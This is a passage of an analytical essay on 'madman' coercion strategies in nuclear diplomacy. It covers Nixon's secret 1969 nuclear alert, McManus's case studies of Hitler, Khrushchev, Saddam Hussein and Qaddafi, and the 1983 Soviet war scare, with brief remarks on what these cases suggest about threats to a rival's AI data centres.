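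Anthony Lake, one of the aides working on the plan, asked what else the United States would do at such a high level of escalation once it had set the precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed. Both questions are worth asking about any madman strategy, because if an opponent defies a threat that seems crazy, the side that made it is left looking for something more extreme.

In early October Nixon called off the operation. One reason was that the threats had not moved Hanoi, as the summary of Burr and Kimball's book in the Wilson Center's *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* mentions. Another was the American antiwar movement, which had planned huge demonstrations for the middle of October and again for the middle of November. On 29 September Nixon told Kissinger that an attack between the two might build up a "massive adverse reaction" with "horrible results." He asked whether they could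 strike before 15 October instead. Kissinger said they could, but that it would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them." (A deadline is also a kind of promise, since the target expects peace until it arrives.)

Laird gave more reasons in a severe critique of a parallel attack plan, Pruning Knife, which the Joint Chiefs had commissioned. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought a blockade would disrupt North Vietnam only temporarily, because the country could draw on its stocks and import goods overland. The United States might lose more than 100 bombers in five days. American mines or bombs might also sink foreign ships and cause a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Laird doubted that the plan would be decisive.

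It isn't clear which of these considerations mattered most to Nixon, but they are ordinary worries for an elected politician, and he responded to them in an ordinary way. North Vietnam's leaders could not read his telephone transcripts, but they could see the demonstrations near the White House, which made it harder for him to convince them that nothing restrained him.

### The readiness test

Nixon now had a deadline but no attack planned for it. On 9 October Haig telephoned the Pentagon to say that Kissinger wanted a set of military actions that would show the Soviet Union convincingly that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November." The official name for this became the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test.

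An outline plan published by the National Security Archive required the actions to be obvious to the Soviets but not threatening. They also had to cost nothing extra, require no consultation with allies, and have a plausible public explanation. Wheeler ordered the commanders not to change the official alert level. Some forces would continue the measures until American intelligence showed that the Soviets had noticed.

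The first step was to halt training flights. An air force that does this can get more aircraft ready for war, so a sudden halt can look like preparation for an attack. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, stopped its training flights around 13 October and put more bombers on alert on the ground. Its missiles were always on high alert, so they could not signal much. Messages from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1969) extended the halt to training flights near Korea from 15 October and told units there to restore aircraft that had dropped off nuclear alert.

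On 15 October Wheeler proposed a second round of measures, to run until the end of the month. He promised "an increase in intensity of signals received by the Soviets" in his *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. The new measures included the use of aircraft carriers in the Atlantic and destroyers in the Gulf of Aden. In the Pacific, American warships began following Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong. On 20 October the destroyer Orleck caught up with one of them, the Svirsk, and launched a small drone to film the Soviet crew as they noticed the destroyer.

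The last and most dramatic step was Giant Lance, which lasted from 27 to 30 October. B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew long patrols in the far north, where Soviet radar might see them, and then went home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's plan, *Additional Actions for US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), put the bombers on a set circuit called Eielson Orbit-East (Eielson is an air base in Alaska). The historian Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describes 18 of them racing towards the eastern border of the Soviet Union for 18 hours, which makes it sound as if they were on their way to attack rather than flying loops.

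Hardly anyone involved knew the purpose of the alert. Wheeler knew what the White House wanted the Soviets to notice, but not how it wanted them to respond. His commanders heard that they were testing their readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. Strategic Air Command got no information about the purpose, and its officers guessed that it had something to do with the Vietnam talks and a speech Nixon had announced for 3 November. A week after the alert ended, Wheeler wrote to Laird that its success was difficult to measure, "since… the objectives of the test are unknown," and suggested that next time someone should tell the two of them and the senior commanders what the objectives were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes this letter.

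### How it could have gone wrong

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri concluded that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective. Sagan is a political scientist known for his work on nuclear accidents, and Suri is the historian who wrote the account of the bombers.

The armed flights were obviously dangerous. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs had crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered radioactive material over the ice, and the United States stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons soon afterwards. Giant Lance resumed armed flights for a few days to make an impression on the Soviet Union.

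The alert also risked a misunderstanding with the Soviets, which could have been worse than a crash. The Defense Department had already scheduled its annual war game, High Heels, for the same month. Commanders all over the world would practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons, including sending practice messages. American intelligence officials feared that the Soviets would intercept one of these messages while also watching real bombers go on alert. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that the combination "could cause a hazardous situation." The extra radio traffic could also delay urgent reports of how the Soviets were reacting.

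Laird wanted to postpone the readiness test until High Heels was over, but Kissinger refused. Laird then limited the war game to officials in the Washington area, a sensible change that probably removed much of the danger. But officials spotted the conflict because both events were on the calendar. They could not have planned in the same way for a Soviet exercise or a foreign crisis, and in October 1969 there was a serious crisis on the Sino-Soviet border.

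The orders also changed as they passed down the chain of command. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri found that officials fought some of the president's orders, ignored others and often carried them out only in part. Military commanders interpreted still other orders more vigorously, in ways that suited their own organisations. Sagan and Suri call the alert "loosely coupled" to what Nixon had ordered. This is bad for safety and also spoils the signal, because a movement that Soviet analysts were trying to interpret might have reflected a commander's preferences rather than Nixon's intentions.

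### Was it about Vietnam or China?

Historians disagree about the alert's purpose. The State Department's editors, who had full access to the classified record, wrote in the department's documentary history that the record "offers no definitive explanation," and they set out two possibilities.

One explanation is that Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to believe he might attack North Vietnam with nuclear weapons, so that they would press Hanoi to negotiate. Burr and Kimball hold this view, as do Sagan and Suri. If so, the alert was an indirect form of what the literature on coercion calls compellence, since the Soviets were supposed to compel Hanoi.

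The other explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China. The two countries had fought along their border that March, and American intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China was making progress with its weapons. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the tests of that September records Kissinger telling Nixon that China had managed its first underground nuclear explosion. A Soviet strike would have been a preventive attack on a rival's dangerous technology, so it is a closer precedent for bombing a data centre than anything the Americans were planning in Vietnam.

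The evidence for the Vietnam explanation is stronger. The request to the Pentagon mentioned 1 November, Hanoi's deadline. Kissinger had sent Nixon an outline of Duck Hook in late July or early August that already included a heightened alert for the Pacific forces and the Strategic Air Command. American ships followed Soviet vessels bound for Haiphong, which is hard to explain as an effort to protect China. The White House also kept the reports on Soviet reactions in its Vietnam files. When Laird's staff prepared him for a meeting on 20 October, they asked whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources had detected the tests but did not mention China, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

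Kissinger's telephone calls that day also fit the Vietnam explanation better, because he sounds more like he was hoping for a big gain than trying to prevent a nuclear attack. He told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that "it would be sheer gold if we could get away with it," and gave it a 30 percent chance. Less than an hour and a half later, he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that something they were doing had a 10 percent chance and "no business succeeding." The State Department's editors, in their notes to Wheeler's memorandum, take both remarks to be about the alert, although Kissinger did not name it.

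The evidence for the China explanation is the intelligence reports and a line in Kissinger's memoirs, which says that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against Chinese facilities. Kissinger may have been referring to the alert, but he did not say so, and he did not mention it elsewhere in the memoirs. Nixon may have had both purposes in mind, since an order to prepare for a confrontation with the Soviet Union would have served either.

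Even if the alert was meant to deter a Soviet attack on China, it is very doubtful that this is why the Soviet Union never attacked. Soviet leaders may have discussed a strike without ever deciding on one. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, on 11 September, a month before the alert, and the two governments opened talks about their border on 20 October. The danger may therefore already have been falling for reasons unrelated to the alert. No document has emerged from Moscow in which a Soviet leader cited the alert as a reason not to attack China.

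### What Moscow noticed

For a signal like this to succeed, the target has to see it, connect it with the right demand, believe the threat behind it and then do what the sender wants.

The Soviets almost certainly saw some of it. They could hardly have missed the destroyer behind the Svirsk. In a heavily censored list published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts went through Soviet and Chinese military movements during the alert and judged which ones were reactions to it. They doubted that one Soviet action was, because it came less than two hours after the bombers stopped flying and seemed confined to the Far East. They thought another probably reflected Soviet interest in High Heels, which the Soviets knew about. A third might have been a response to the halt in bomber flights, or to a similar halt in Europe, or both. China had gone on alert as well, and the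 analysts did not know why. (Historians usually attribute this to Chinese fears of a Soviet surprise attack.)

If the analysts in Washington, who knew about the alert, could not tell which movements belonged to it, the analysts in Moscow probably could not either. They had to distinguish a secret American signal from a war game and routine naval activity while the Soviet Union was in a crisis with China.

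The Soviets did not seem very worried by whatever they saw. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of "acute concern by the Soviets" and no trace of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. Giant Lance began that day, so the report covers the milder measures and is little help in judging the Soviet reaction to the armed bombers. No better evidence of alarm has appeared since. According to the National Security Archive, nothing from the Soviet side, including the memoirs of Dobrynin and the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, indicates that Soviet leaders were aware of the alert. Memoirs are limited evidence, however, because officials leave things out, as Kissinger did, and Soviet military archives might show otherwise.

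The Soviets would have found the signal harder to understand than to detect. Nobody told them that the bombers had anything to do with Vietnam. The White House expected them to notice a pattern of aircraft and ship movements, remember the 1 November deadline and conclude that Nixon was preparing to do something terrible to North Vietnam. They could just as easily have concluded that the alert was about China or was an exercise. American historians still disagree about what it was for, even after decades of access to secret documents.

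This seems to be a general weakness of military signals, and it would probably affect a demand that a rival halt an AI project. A rival that sees bombers on alert may conclude that a leader is willing to fight, but it cannot tell from the bombers which data centre he wants closed. If the two countries were also quarrelling over Taiwan, the rival might connect the alert with Taiwan. This is an inference from one old case, though it is hard to see why AI would make the problem easier.

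The most interesting evidence of what the Soviets believed comes from 20 October, a week into the alert, when Dobrynin met Nixon at the White House to say that Moscow was ready to start talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Nixon complained at length about the lack of Soviet help over Vietnam and warned that the United States would have to end the war in its own way. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Nixon was afraid of sharing the fate of Lyndon Johnson, whose presidency the war had ruined. He thought Nixon had become so emotional about the war that he could not control himself even in front of a foreign ambassador.

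The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, thought Nixon was losing control of himself, which is partly what a madman strategy is meant to achieve. But Dobrynin's explanation for it made Nixon seem weak and under pressure at home. An opponent can believe that a leader is upset without believing that he will start a nuclear war. Dobrynin's impression also came from Nixon's behaviour in the room, and as far as anyone can tell, the bombers did not contribute to it.

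The alert's design may also have made the threat less believable. Haldeman described a Nixon whom nobody could restrain, but the alert came with instructions not to threaten anyone, not to change the official alert level and to have an explanation ready for the press. This caution was sensible because the alert risked provoking a first strike, but a carefully rehearsed alert is evidence that a government is in control of itself.

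Even if Soviet leaders had seen, understood and believed the signal, the alert could have worked only if it frightened them enough to pressure Hanoi and Hanoi then gave way. Kissinger had claimed in a March memorandum that there was "no question" that the Soviets could play a major role in ending the war if they put pressure on Hanoi. But the Soviets did not control North Vietnam, which could also turn to China for help and had already disregarded Nixon's direct threats.

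The National Security Archive judges that the alert had no effect on Moscow's Vietnam policy or on Hanoi's position in Paris. Nixon did not attack when the 1 November deadline passed. Two days later, he asked the "silent majority" of Americans on television to be patient while he gradually withdrew US troops. He did not mine Haiphong until May 1972, after North Vietnam had launched a major offensive in the South. By then, Hanoi had known for two and a half years that his deadlines could pass without an attack.

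## Four leaders whose opponents thought them mad

As far as anyone can tell, nobody in Moscow thought Nixon mad enough to start a nuclear war, so his alert is a poor test of what happens when a leader's opponents believe he is mad. McManus studied four dictators whom foreign officials did call mad. Adolf Hitler got what he demanded in 1938. Nikita Khrushchev did not get West Berlin, and the United States attacked both Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi. McManus thinks these results depended a good deal on the kind of madness each man's opponents saw in him.

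### Sorting leaders by how others expect them to behave

McManus sorts leaders by what their opponents expect them to do, rather than trying to diagnose them. Psychologists who examine the same patient often disagree, and a government in a crisis mostly needs to know whether the other leader will attack, whatever the medical reason. She asks two questions about each leader.

One question, which builds on Ellsberg's distinction, is whether the leader has extreme preferences or sometimes makes non-rational choices. A leader making a non-rational choice acts without weighing the consequences, most often because he is angry. Even an occasional lapse is enough to frighten people if it could start a war.

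The other question is whether the madness is situational or dispositional. A leader whose madness is situational acts rationally until someone provokes him. If it is dispositional, he may attack unprovoked because of a mood or a delusion.

| | Extreme preferences | Non-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
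| **Dispositional** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein and the George W. Bush administration) | Harmful (Qaddafi and the Reagan administration) |

McManus predicts that extreme preferences about a single issue will help a leader most, because his opponents can be almost certain of war if they refuse and still hope for peace if they give in. A bad temper should help less, since a determined opponent may risk defying him. Dispositional madness of either sort should hurt him, because of the commitment problem.

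### Hitler and the Sudetenland

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia inhabited by ethnic Germans, and threatened war if he did not get it. British leaders had been calling him mad for some time. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, complained that month that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on "one man and he is half mad." The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told an American that Hitler was a madman "for all practical purposes." Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, thought megalomania might have driven Hitler insane.

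They did not mean that he was unable to reason. After meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity." Henderson complained that Hitler's "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless." Hitler seemed obsessed with the Sudetenland and indifferent to the cost of a war over it. Chamberlain was certain that refusing him would mean war, so by that point the threat was about as credible as a threat can be.

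But if Hitler was going to keep making demands, the certainty of war over the Sudetenland might have been a reason to fight him at once. Hitler seems to have understood this. He assured Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he had no wish to bring people of other races into Germany. Chamberlain had held much the same view since at least March, when he told the cabinet that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy. In late September he told his closest colleagues he was satisfied that Hitler was speaking the truth. Alexander Cadogan of the Foreign Office argued against war on the grounds that Hitler would pose no further military threat once he had the Sudetenland. At the end of the month Britain and France conceded the Sudetenland in the Munich Agreement.

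The belief proved false in March 1939, when Hitler occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands, where most people were not German. About two weeks later Britain promised to defend Poland, and it went to war when Hitler invaded Poland that September.

McManus's account stops at Munich, but later events are some of the best evidence for her argument. Hitler's threats were presumably no less believable in 1939 than in 1938, but the British no longer believed that he would ever be satisfied, and they stopped giving in. Britain had also rearmed by then, so the change in belief may not fully explain the change in policy.

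It is harder to say how much the false belief contributed to Munich. The British dreaded another war and greatly feared German military power, so they might well have yielded to a calm and reasonable leader with the same army. McManus notes that officials disagreed about Hitler's aims, and that Chamberlain quite likely exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win approval for the agreement. But Chamberlain would have had little reason to exaggerate unless his colleagues cared whether Hitler would stop.

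The most successful of the four leaders therefore got his way partly by lying about the extent of his ambitions. That is probably harder now, because politicians have cited Munich ever since as a reason to distrust an aggressor who says a demand is his last. This suggests that a leader who threatened to bomb a rival's data centres would need the rival to believe that closing them was his only demand.

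### Khrushchev and Berlin

West Berlin was a capitalist enclave in the middle of communist East Germany, and American, British and French forces had a right of access to it. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the three governments six months to agree to make West Berlin a "free city." Otherwise he would sign a treaty with East Germany that ended their access, and they would have to leave or risk a war.

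He had reasons for this that a sane leader might have shared. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, point out that NATO had decided the previous December to station nuclear missiles in Europe, and that West Germany would soon have nuclear-armed missiles on its soil for the first time.

Western officials had worried about Khrushchev's temper for years. In 1956 John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that Khrushchev was "obviously intoxicated much of the time" and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. He said earlier Soviet leaders had mostly been "the chess-playing type." Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, called Khrushchev "a madman like Hitler capable of anything."

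Most officials thought comparing Khrushchev to Hitler went too far. When Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked whether Khrushchev was that sort of megalomaniac, his ambassador in Moscow, Patrick Reilly, answered that Khrushchev was a normal human being with a normal family life, and mentioned the son he had lost in the Second World War. Officials generally assumed that Khrushchev would not calmly decide to go to war over Berlin, but some feared he would start a war in a rage. After Macmillan visited Moscow in early 1959, Reilly thought it would be hard to stand firm without provoking a "wild emotional reaction."

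The British were ready to make concessions. They wanted to recognise East Germany and negotiate a new agreement on access to Berlin. Eisenhower regretted that the United States had committed itself so heavily to the city, but he thought backing down would gravely damage the country's position in the world. According to the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis, 1958-1962*, a failure in Berlin could have disrupted NATO and weakened American influence in West Germany.

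Here two governments responded differently to the same threats from the same man. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, giving up Berlin looked more costly to the Americans, so their critical risk was higher. A modest chance that Khrushchev would lose his head could move the British without moving Eisenhower. (The British also thought that chance was greater, so the difference in cost may not be the whole explanation.)

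All three governments formally refused to leave, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline. The CIA says he did so in May 1959, when the four countries' foreign ministers met for a conference that settled very little. McManus says Khrushchev disavowed the ultimatum in September, the month he visited Eisenhower at Camp David. Khrushchev gained something from the visit, but West Berlin's status did not change.

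Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Brinkmanship Busts*, doubt that such threats frighten anyone much. They count Khrushchev's among the nine failed attempts at nuclear coercion they examine. The leaders did more or less what theorists recommend, alerting or moving their nuclear forces and appearing willing to use them. Their targets questioned every threat to some degree and largely dismissed the possibility of nuclear escalation. Sechser and Fuhrmann think this was mostly because carrying out a nuclear threat would have such serious consequences for the country making it, and the stakes were usually too low to justify them.

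"Largely dismissed" seems too strong for the first months of the Berlin crisis. The papers that McManus cites show that in November 1958 Pentagon officials thought Soviet military action was likely, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to "fight our way through" to the city. Dulles at first expected Khrushchev to carry out his threat. But his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, thought Khrushchev would back down, and CIA analysts expected Moscow to try hard to negotiate before it acted.

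Sechser and Fuhrmann's description fits better later on, because Khrushchev seemed less mad the longer Western officials knew him. A crisis that lasts for months gives the other side time to study a leader's behavior. By February 1959 Dulles expected Khrushchev to give way at the last minute. In March a State Department report described his mood swings as strategic. Averell Harriman, who had heard him say that the rockets would fly automatically, thought the performance was "all bluff," though he worried that Khrushchev might overplay his hand. Nixon, then vice president, watched him pound the table in Moscow that summer and concluded that it was all for show. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) quotes Nixon's remark that the conductor of a brass band would have envied Khrushchev's gestures.

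Part of Khrushchev's threat never reached the Americans. He had moved medium-range nuclear missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence mostly missed the deployment and understood its full extent only much later.

In 1961 Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy, whom he thought he could bully. He threatened to wipe out West Germany, and told one of Kennedy's advisers that Kennedy would be the last American president if he started a war. At their summit in Vienna that June, Kennedy spoke of a nuclear exchange that would kill seventy million people in ten minutes. Kennedy recalled that Khrushchev "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'" Such a clear display of indifference to the deaths a war would cause seems only to have made Kennedy more determined. Khrushchev then ordered a test of the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear device ever built. Soviet scientists exploded it in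 late October, after he had already dropped the issue and walled off West Berlin instead.

In *The Madman Myth* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann compare more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001. States with nuclear weapons got their way no more often than states without them. *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, gives the rates as 20 percent for nuclear states and 32 percent for the others. Kyle Beardsley, one of the reviewers, warns that this doesn't prove nuclear weapons give no advantage, since states that already struggle to get their way may be the ones that build them. He also observes that the major failures all involved a nuclear power trying to coerce another nuclear power or a country protected by one. Those failures are therefore an unreliable guide to nuclear threats in general, but a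 better guide to a threat between the United States and China.

Replying to Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann allow that a nuclear threat would be much more credible if the coercer's survival were in danger. Usually it isn't, and coercers have often lived for years without the thing they demand, as Khrushchev had in Berlin. If a government sincerely believed that a rival's new AI project threatened its survival, the stakes would make its threat believable, and its leader would have little need to seem mad. This is an inference, since none of these scholars was writing about AI.

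### Saddam Hussein and the invasion of Iraq

Saddam Hussein's confrontation with the George W. Bush administration was different because the Americans were making most of the demands. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to let United Nations inspectors dismantle its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Saddam obstructed the inspectors and forced them out in 1998. After some airstrikes, the Clinton administration largely tolerated their absence. Saddam's reputation affected whether he could deter an American attack and whether anyone in Washington would believe his promises.

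Intelligence analysts did not think Saddam Hussein was irrational. In November 2002 British defence analysts called him a "judicious political calculator," but they also thought he liked taking risks and had a distorted view of what he stood to gain or lose. They reported that he wanted history to remember him alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who had both captured Jerusalem. State Department analysts warned that he might prefer to go down fighting rather than give in. In McManus's terms, he had extreme preferences, and nobody could tell how far they extended. Bush called him a "madman" and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box."

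This view of Saddam made a preventive attack seem sensible. If his ambitions had no limit, he was probably building terrible weapons in secret, and nobody could rely on deterring him from using them. He would also keep trying to expand his power with or without them, so a war was probably coming anyway. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official who helped make the case for invading, wrote that Bush found the risk of a later war "on Saddam's terms" unacceptable. Readmitting inspectors in late 2002 did not help Iraq, because officials who believed all this saw a concession as little evidence of what Saddam would do in a year or two.

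The Clinton administration had reached a different conclusion about Saddam. Its intelligence analysts thought he cared most about preserving his regime, and noted that others had deterred him before. His character had presumably not changed much by 2002, but different people were now judging him, in a country still shocked by the attacks of 11 September 2001.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to search for the weapons, found that Iraq's capability had essentially been gone since 1991. Duelfer (2010), who led the group in 2004, wrote that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks when American troops took Baghdad. But Bush's officials were partly right, since Saddam did want to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended. According to the group's chapter on *Regime Strategic Intent*, he had no written plan, and his lieutenants knew of his intention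 from their long association with him and his occasional remarks.

Saddam was thinking mainly of Iran, which had fought a long war with Iraq in the 1980s. Balancing Israel and gaining status among Arab countries came second. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Duelfer found that Saddam had deliberately kept people guessing about his weapons, mostly to deter Iran and not to threaten the United States. He was so secretive that until late 2002 many of his own senior officers were unsure whether Iraq had any.

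With little else to go on, the Americans took a bluff meant for Iran as evidence of a danger to themselves. PBS (2004) reported Duelfer's view that American analysts lacked "ground truth" because the United States had very few sources inside Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes the Iraq Survey Group's judgment that Saddam dominated his regime so completely that its strategic intent "was his alone." With no documents to read and no policy committee to spy on, analysts had to rely heavily on guesses about Saddam's character.

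Saddam misread the Americans as well. He thought his chemical and biological weapons had deterred them from overthrowing him after the Gulf War, as the Arms Control Association reported from Duelfer's testimony. If so, it made sense to leave them wondering. But the coalition had gone to war to free Kuwait, and its leaders had other reasons for stopping there. By 2003 the suspicion that he still had such weapons was the main public argument for removing him. (The group relied partly on interviews with former Iraqi officials, who had reasons to shade their stories. Its failure to find the weapons doesn't depend on what they said.)

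Saddam would have found it difficult to reassure the Americans without also showing Iran that he was weak. And Pauly found that Iraqi leaders no longer believed any amount of compliance would end the sanctions. McManus does not claim that Saddam's reputation alone caused the war. The Bush administration was also inclined to intervene abroad, and Iraq was weak enough to invade.

### Qaddafi and the American air strikes

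Muammar Qaddafi, the ruler of Libya, claimed the Gulf of Sidra as Libyan waters and sponsored terrorist attacks abroad. President Ronald Reagan publicly called him the "mad dog of the Middle East." Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, repeated a rumour that an incurable venereal disease gave Qaddafi bouts of madness, and according to a press leak, the CIA believed he took hallucinogenic drugs. The Saudi king found him incomprehensible, and a top Soviet official also called him a madman.

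American officials seem to have feared that Qaddafi could lash out at any time, without provocation. They sent warships into the Gulf of Sidra, which led to armed clashes. In April 1986, after the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, American aircraft attacked Libya. One target was a barracks that contained a terrorism command centre and Qaddafi's home.

By 1984 Reagan had approved covert operations to remove Qaddafi, and he picked the barracks as a target himself, although officially the Americans were not trying to kill Qaddafi. The White House had also prepared a statement that would have called his death "a fortunate by-product" of self-defence. McManus thinks this fits her theory, since killing a leader makes more sense if you don't think you can influence him.

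I would be surprised

 if a duller dictator had fared much better. The United States was far stronger than Libya, it blamed Libya for an attack on its soldiers, and Reagan's officials worried that doing nothing would make them look weak to other enemies.

However, Reagan said the raid would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior," which suggests he thought Qaddafi could weigh consequences. McManus doubts that changing Qaddafi's behavior was a serious aim, because senior officials' memoirs show no real discussion of how he would react. She also concedes that American officials thought Qaddafi had goals and sometimes pursued them, so he is not a pure example of non-rational choice.

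Qaddafi survived the raid and ruled for another 25 years. In the early 2000s he renounced terrorism and his most dangerous weapons, and relations with the United States improved considerably. This counts against the view that nobody could influence him. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, the Obama administration apparently made little effort to negotiate before it joined the military intervention that led to his death. McManus suggests that officials may still have thought he couldn't be reasoned with, though she had little evidence of their private discussions.

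### How much four cases can prove

The outcomes fit McManus's predictions, but she has only one case of each type, and she chose them knowing how they had ended. Her options were limited because few leaders have both had a clear reputation for madness and been in a well-documented crisis. She describes the study as a test of whether her theory is plausible.

Military strength could explain much of the same pattern. Hitler and Khrushchev could do terrible damage to their opponents, while the United States could attack Iraq or Libya at much less risk. McManus replies that the fear of Saddam becoming stronger was itself a reason to attack him early. She also thinks the Americans would have tolerated a few more provocations from Saddam and Gaddafi if they had not seen a larger pattern of madness. Her reply is reasonable, but to separate the two explanations she would need a powerful leader whom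 opponents thought mad about everything. Hitler after March 1939 comes closest, and the British did decide to fight him.

The leaders also used different strategies. Hitler and Khrushchev demanded a change and threatened force if refused. Saddam and Qaddafi acted first, by throwing out inspectors or sponsoring attacks, and then tried to deter the American response. McManus cites the political scientist Dan Altman's argument that this approach should have helped them, since it left the Americans to start the fighting. But it also means neither case tests whether a leader who seems mad on every issue can win a concession by threatening war.

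Officials also can't simply be taken at their word, because the policies they favored could have shaped their diagnoses. A government that wants to attack a leader has a reason to call him mad, and a prime minister who wants to avoid a war has a reason to decide that the madman's aims are limited. Some of the evidence comes from cabinet discussions and diaries, which are fairly reliable on this point, but much of the evidence about Saddam and Qaddafi comes from memoirs in which officials were defending what they had done.

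The four cases show officials reasoning roughly as McManus's theory predicts. British ministers discussed whether Hitler would stop, and Bush's advisers argued that Saddam never would. Munich casts doubt on any claim that a reputation for madness never helps, but four cases cannot show how often it does, and McManus's own statistical study found that it rarely helps.

### Why Seitz and Talmadge expect failure

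Seitz and Talmadge come close to making that claim. They look at Nixon, Khrushchev, Saddam, Qaddafi and Donald Trump's first term, and conclude that madman behaviour "rarely, if ever, generates success." They do not examine Hitler, the one clear success among McManus's cases.

They think leaders have trouble signaling because targets often miss the message and senders overestimate how clear they have been. Their main example is Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969. They cite later interviews in which Soviet policymakers said they had noticed American forces changing their status in various places but had no idea why. That is more than Soviet memoirs reveal.

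Even a clear threat may not be believed. Leaders acquire their reputations early, so they can't suddenly convince a rival that they are mad. Nixon had a long record as a shrewd politician, and one Soviet official remarked that he regularly exaggerated his intentions. Allies can also make a threat less credible. In 1950, after China entered the Korean War, President Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington to talk him out of using them, and Truman eventually promised to consult the British before any nuclear strike. A president who has to consult a nervous ally does not look uncontrollable. Hiding the threat from allies isn't much better, since it leads to something like Nixon's alert, which was too discreet for the Soviets to interpret. If an American president threatened Chinese data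 centres, Japan and South Korea would presumably object very quickly, because they are within range of Chinese missiles.

Seitz and Talmadge describe an assurance problem much like Pauly's dilemma. They add that a leader who is erratic about everything becomes predictable, because the target expects more demands whatever it concedes. They rely on McManus's research for Saddam and Qaddafi, so the two articles are not independent evidence on this point.

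The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. McManus asks what happens once opponents believe that a leader is mad in a particular way, and leaves open how he could make them believe it. Seitz and Talmadge focus more on whether he can. A reputation for extreme preferences about one issue could be very useful and still be nearly impossible to fake. Khrushchev worked hard at seeming dangerous, but Western leaders increasingly saw through him. Hitler really was willing to fight, and had to fake only his promise to stop.

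## Fear of an attack nobody had planned: Moscow in 1983 and Beijing in 2020

A leader can also frighten a rival by accident. In 1983 Soviet officials publicly accused Ronald Reagan of madness, and some may have feared that he was preparing a nuclear attack. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that China was worried about an attack by the United States, then led by Donald Trump. No evidence has emerged that either president planned one.

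In the earlier arithmetic, a target with this sort of fear assigns a high value to *q*, the probability that it will be attacked even if it complies. The fear makes the target less willing to give in and can also lead it to prepare for war.

### How Soviet leaders saw Reagan

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB before becoming Soviet leader in November 1982, responded by calling Reagan insane and a liar, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* by the CIA historian Fischer. Soviet propaganda compared Reagan to Hitler.

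Andropov could sound much calmer in private. The historian Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Andropov told the head of the Stasi, the East German secret police, in July 1981 that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a ..." He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, by then a private envoy, that the two countries were approaching a "red line" and could reach nuclear war through miscalculation, according to Harriman's notes (National Security Archive 2013). Someone can fear such an accident without thinking the other leader is mad.

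But in May 1981, only two months before he reassured the Stasi, Andropov had told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It is hard to know which statement he believed. He may have exaggerated the threat to get more effort from his staff, or played it down to calm a nervous ally. The memoirs of Dobrynin, who was still the Soviet ambassador in Washington, don't settle the question. Fischer cites them for the view that Andropov was the first Soviet leader since Stalin who seemed to think an American surprise attack possible, while Miles cites them for the view that Soviet policymakers never expected one.

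Reagan's personality can't have been the only cause of the fear. Andropov's report on the KGB's work in 1980, when Jimmy Carter was still president, described detecting an attack in time as the agency's main job. Soviet commanders had lived through Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941, and they were watching the United States develop accurate new missiles that might destroy Soviet missiles before launch. As late as 1985, Soviet experts on America thought a second Carter term would have produced much the same policy as Reagan's first.

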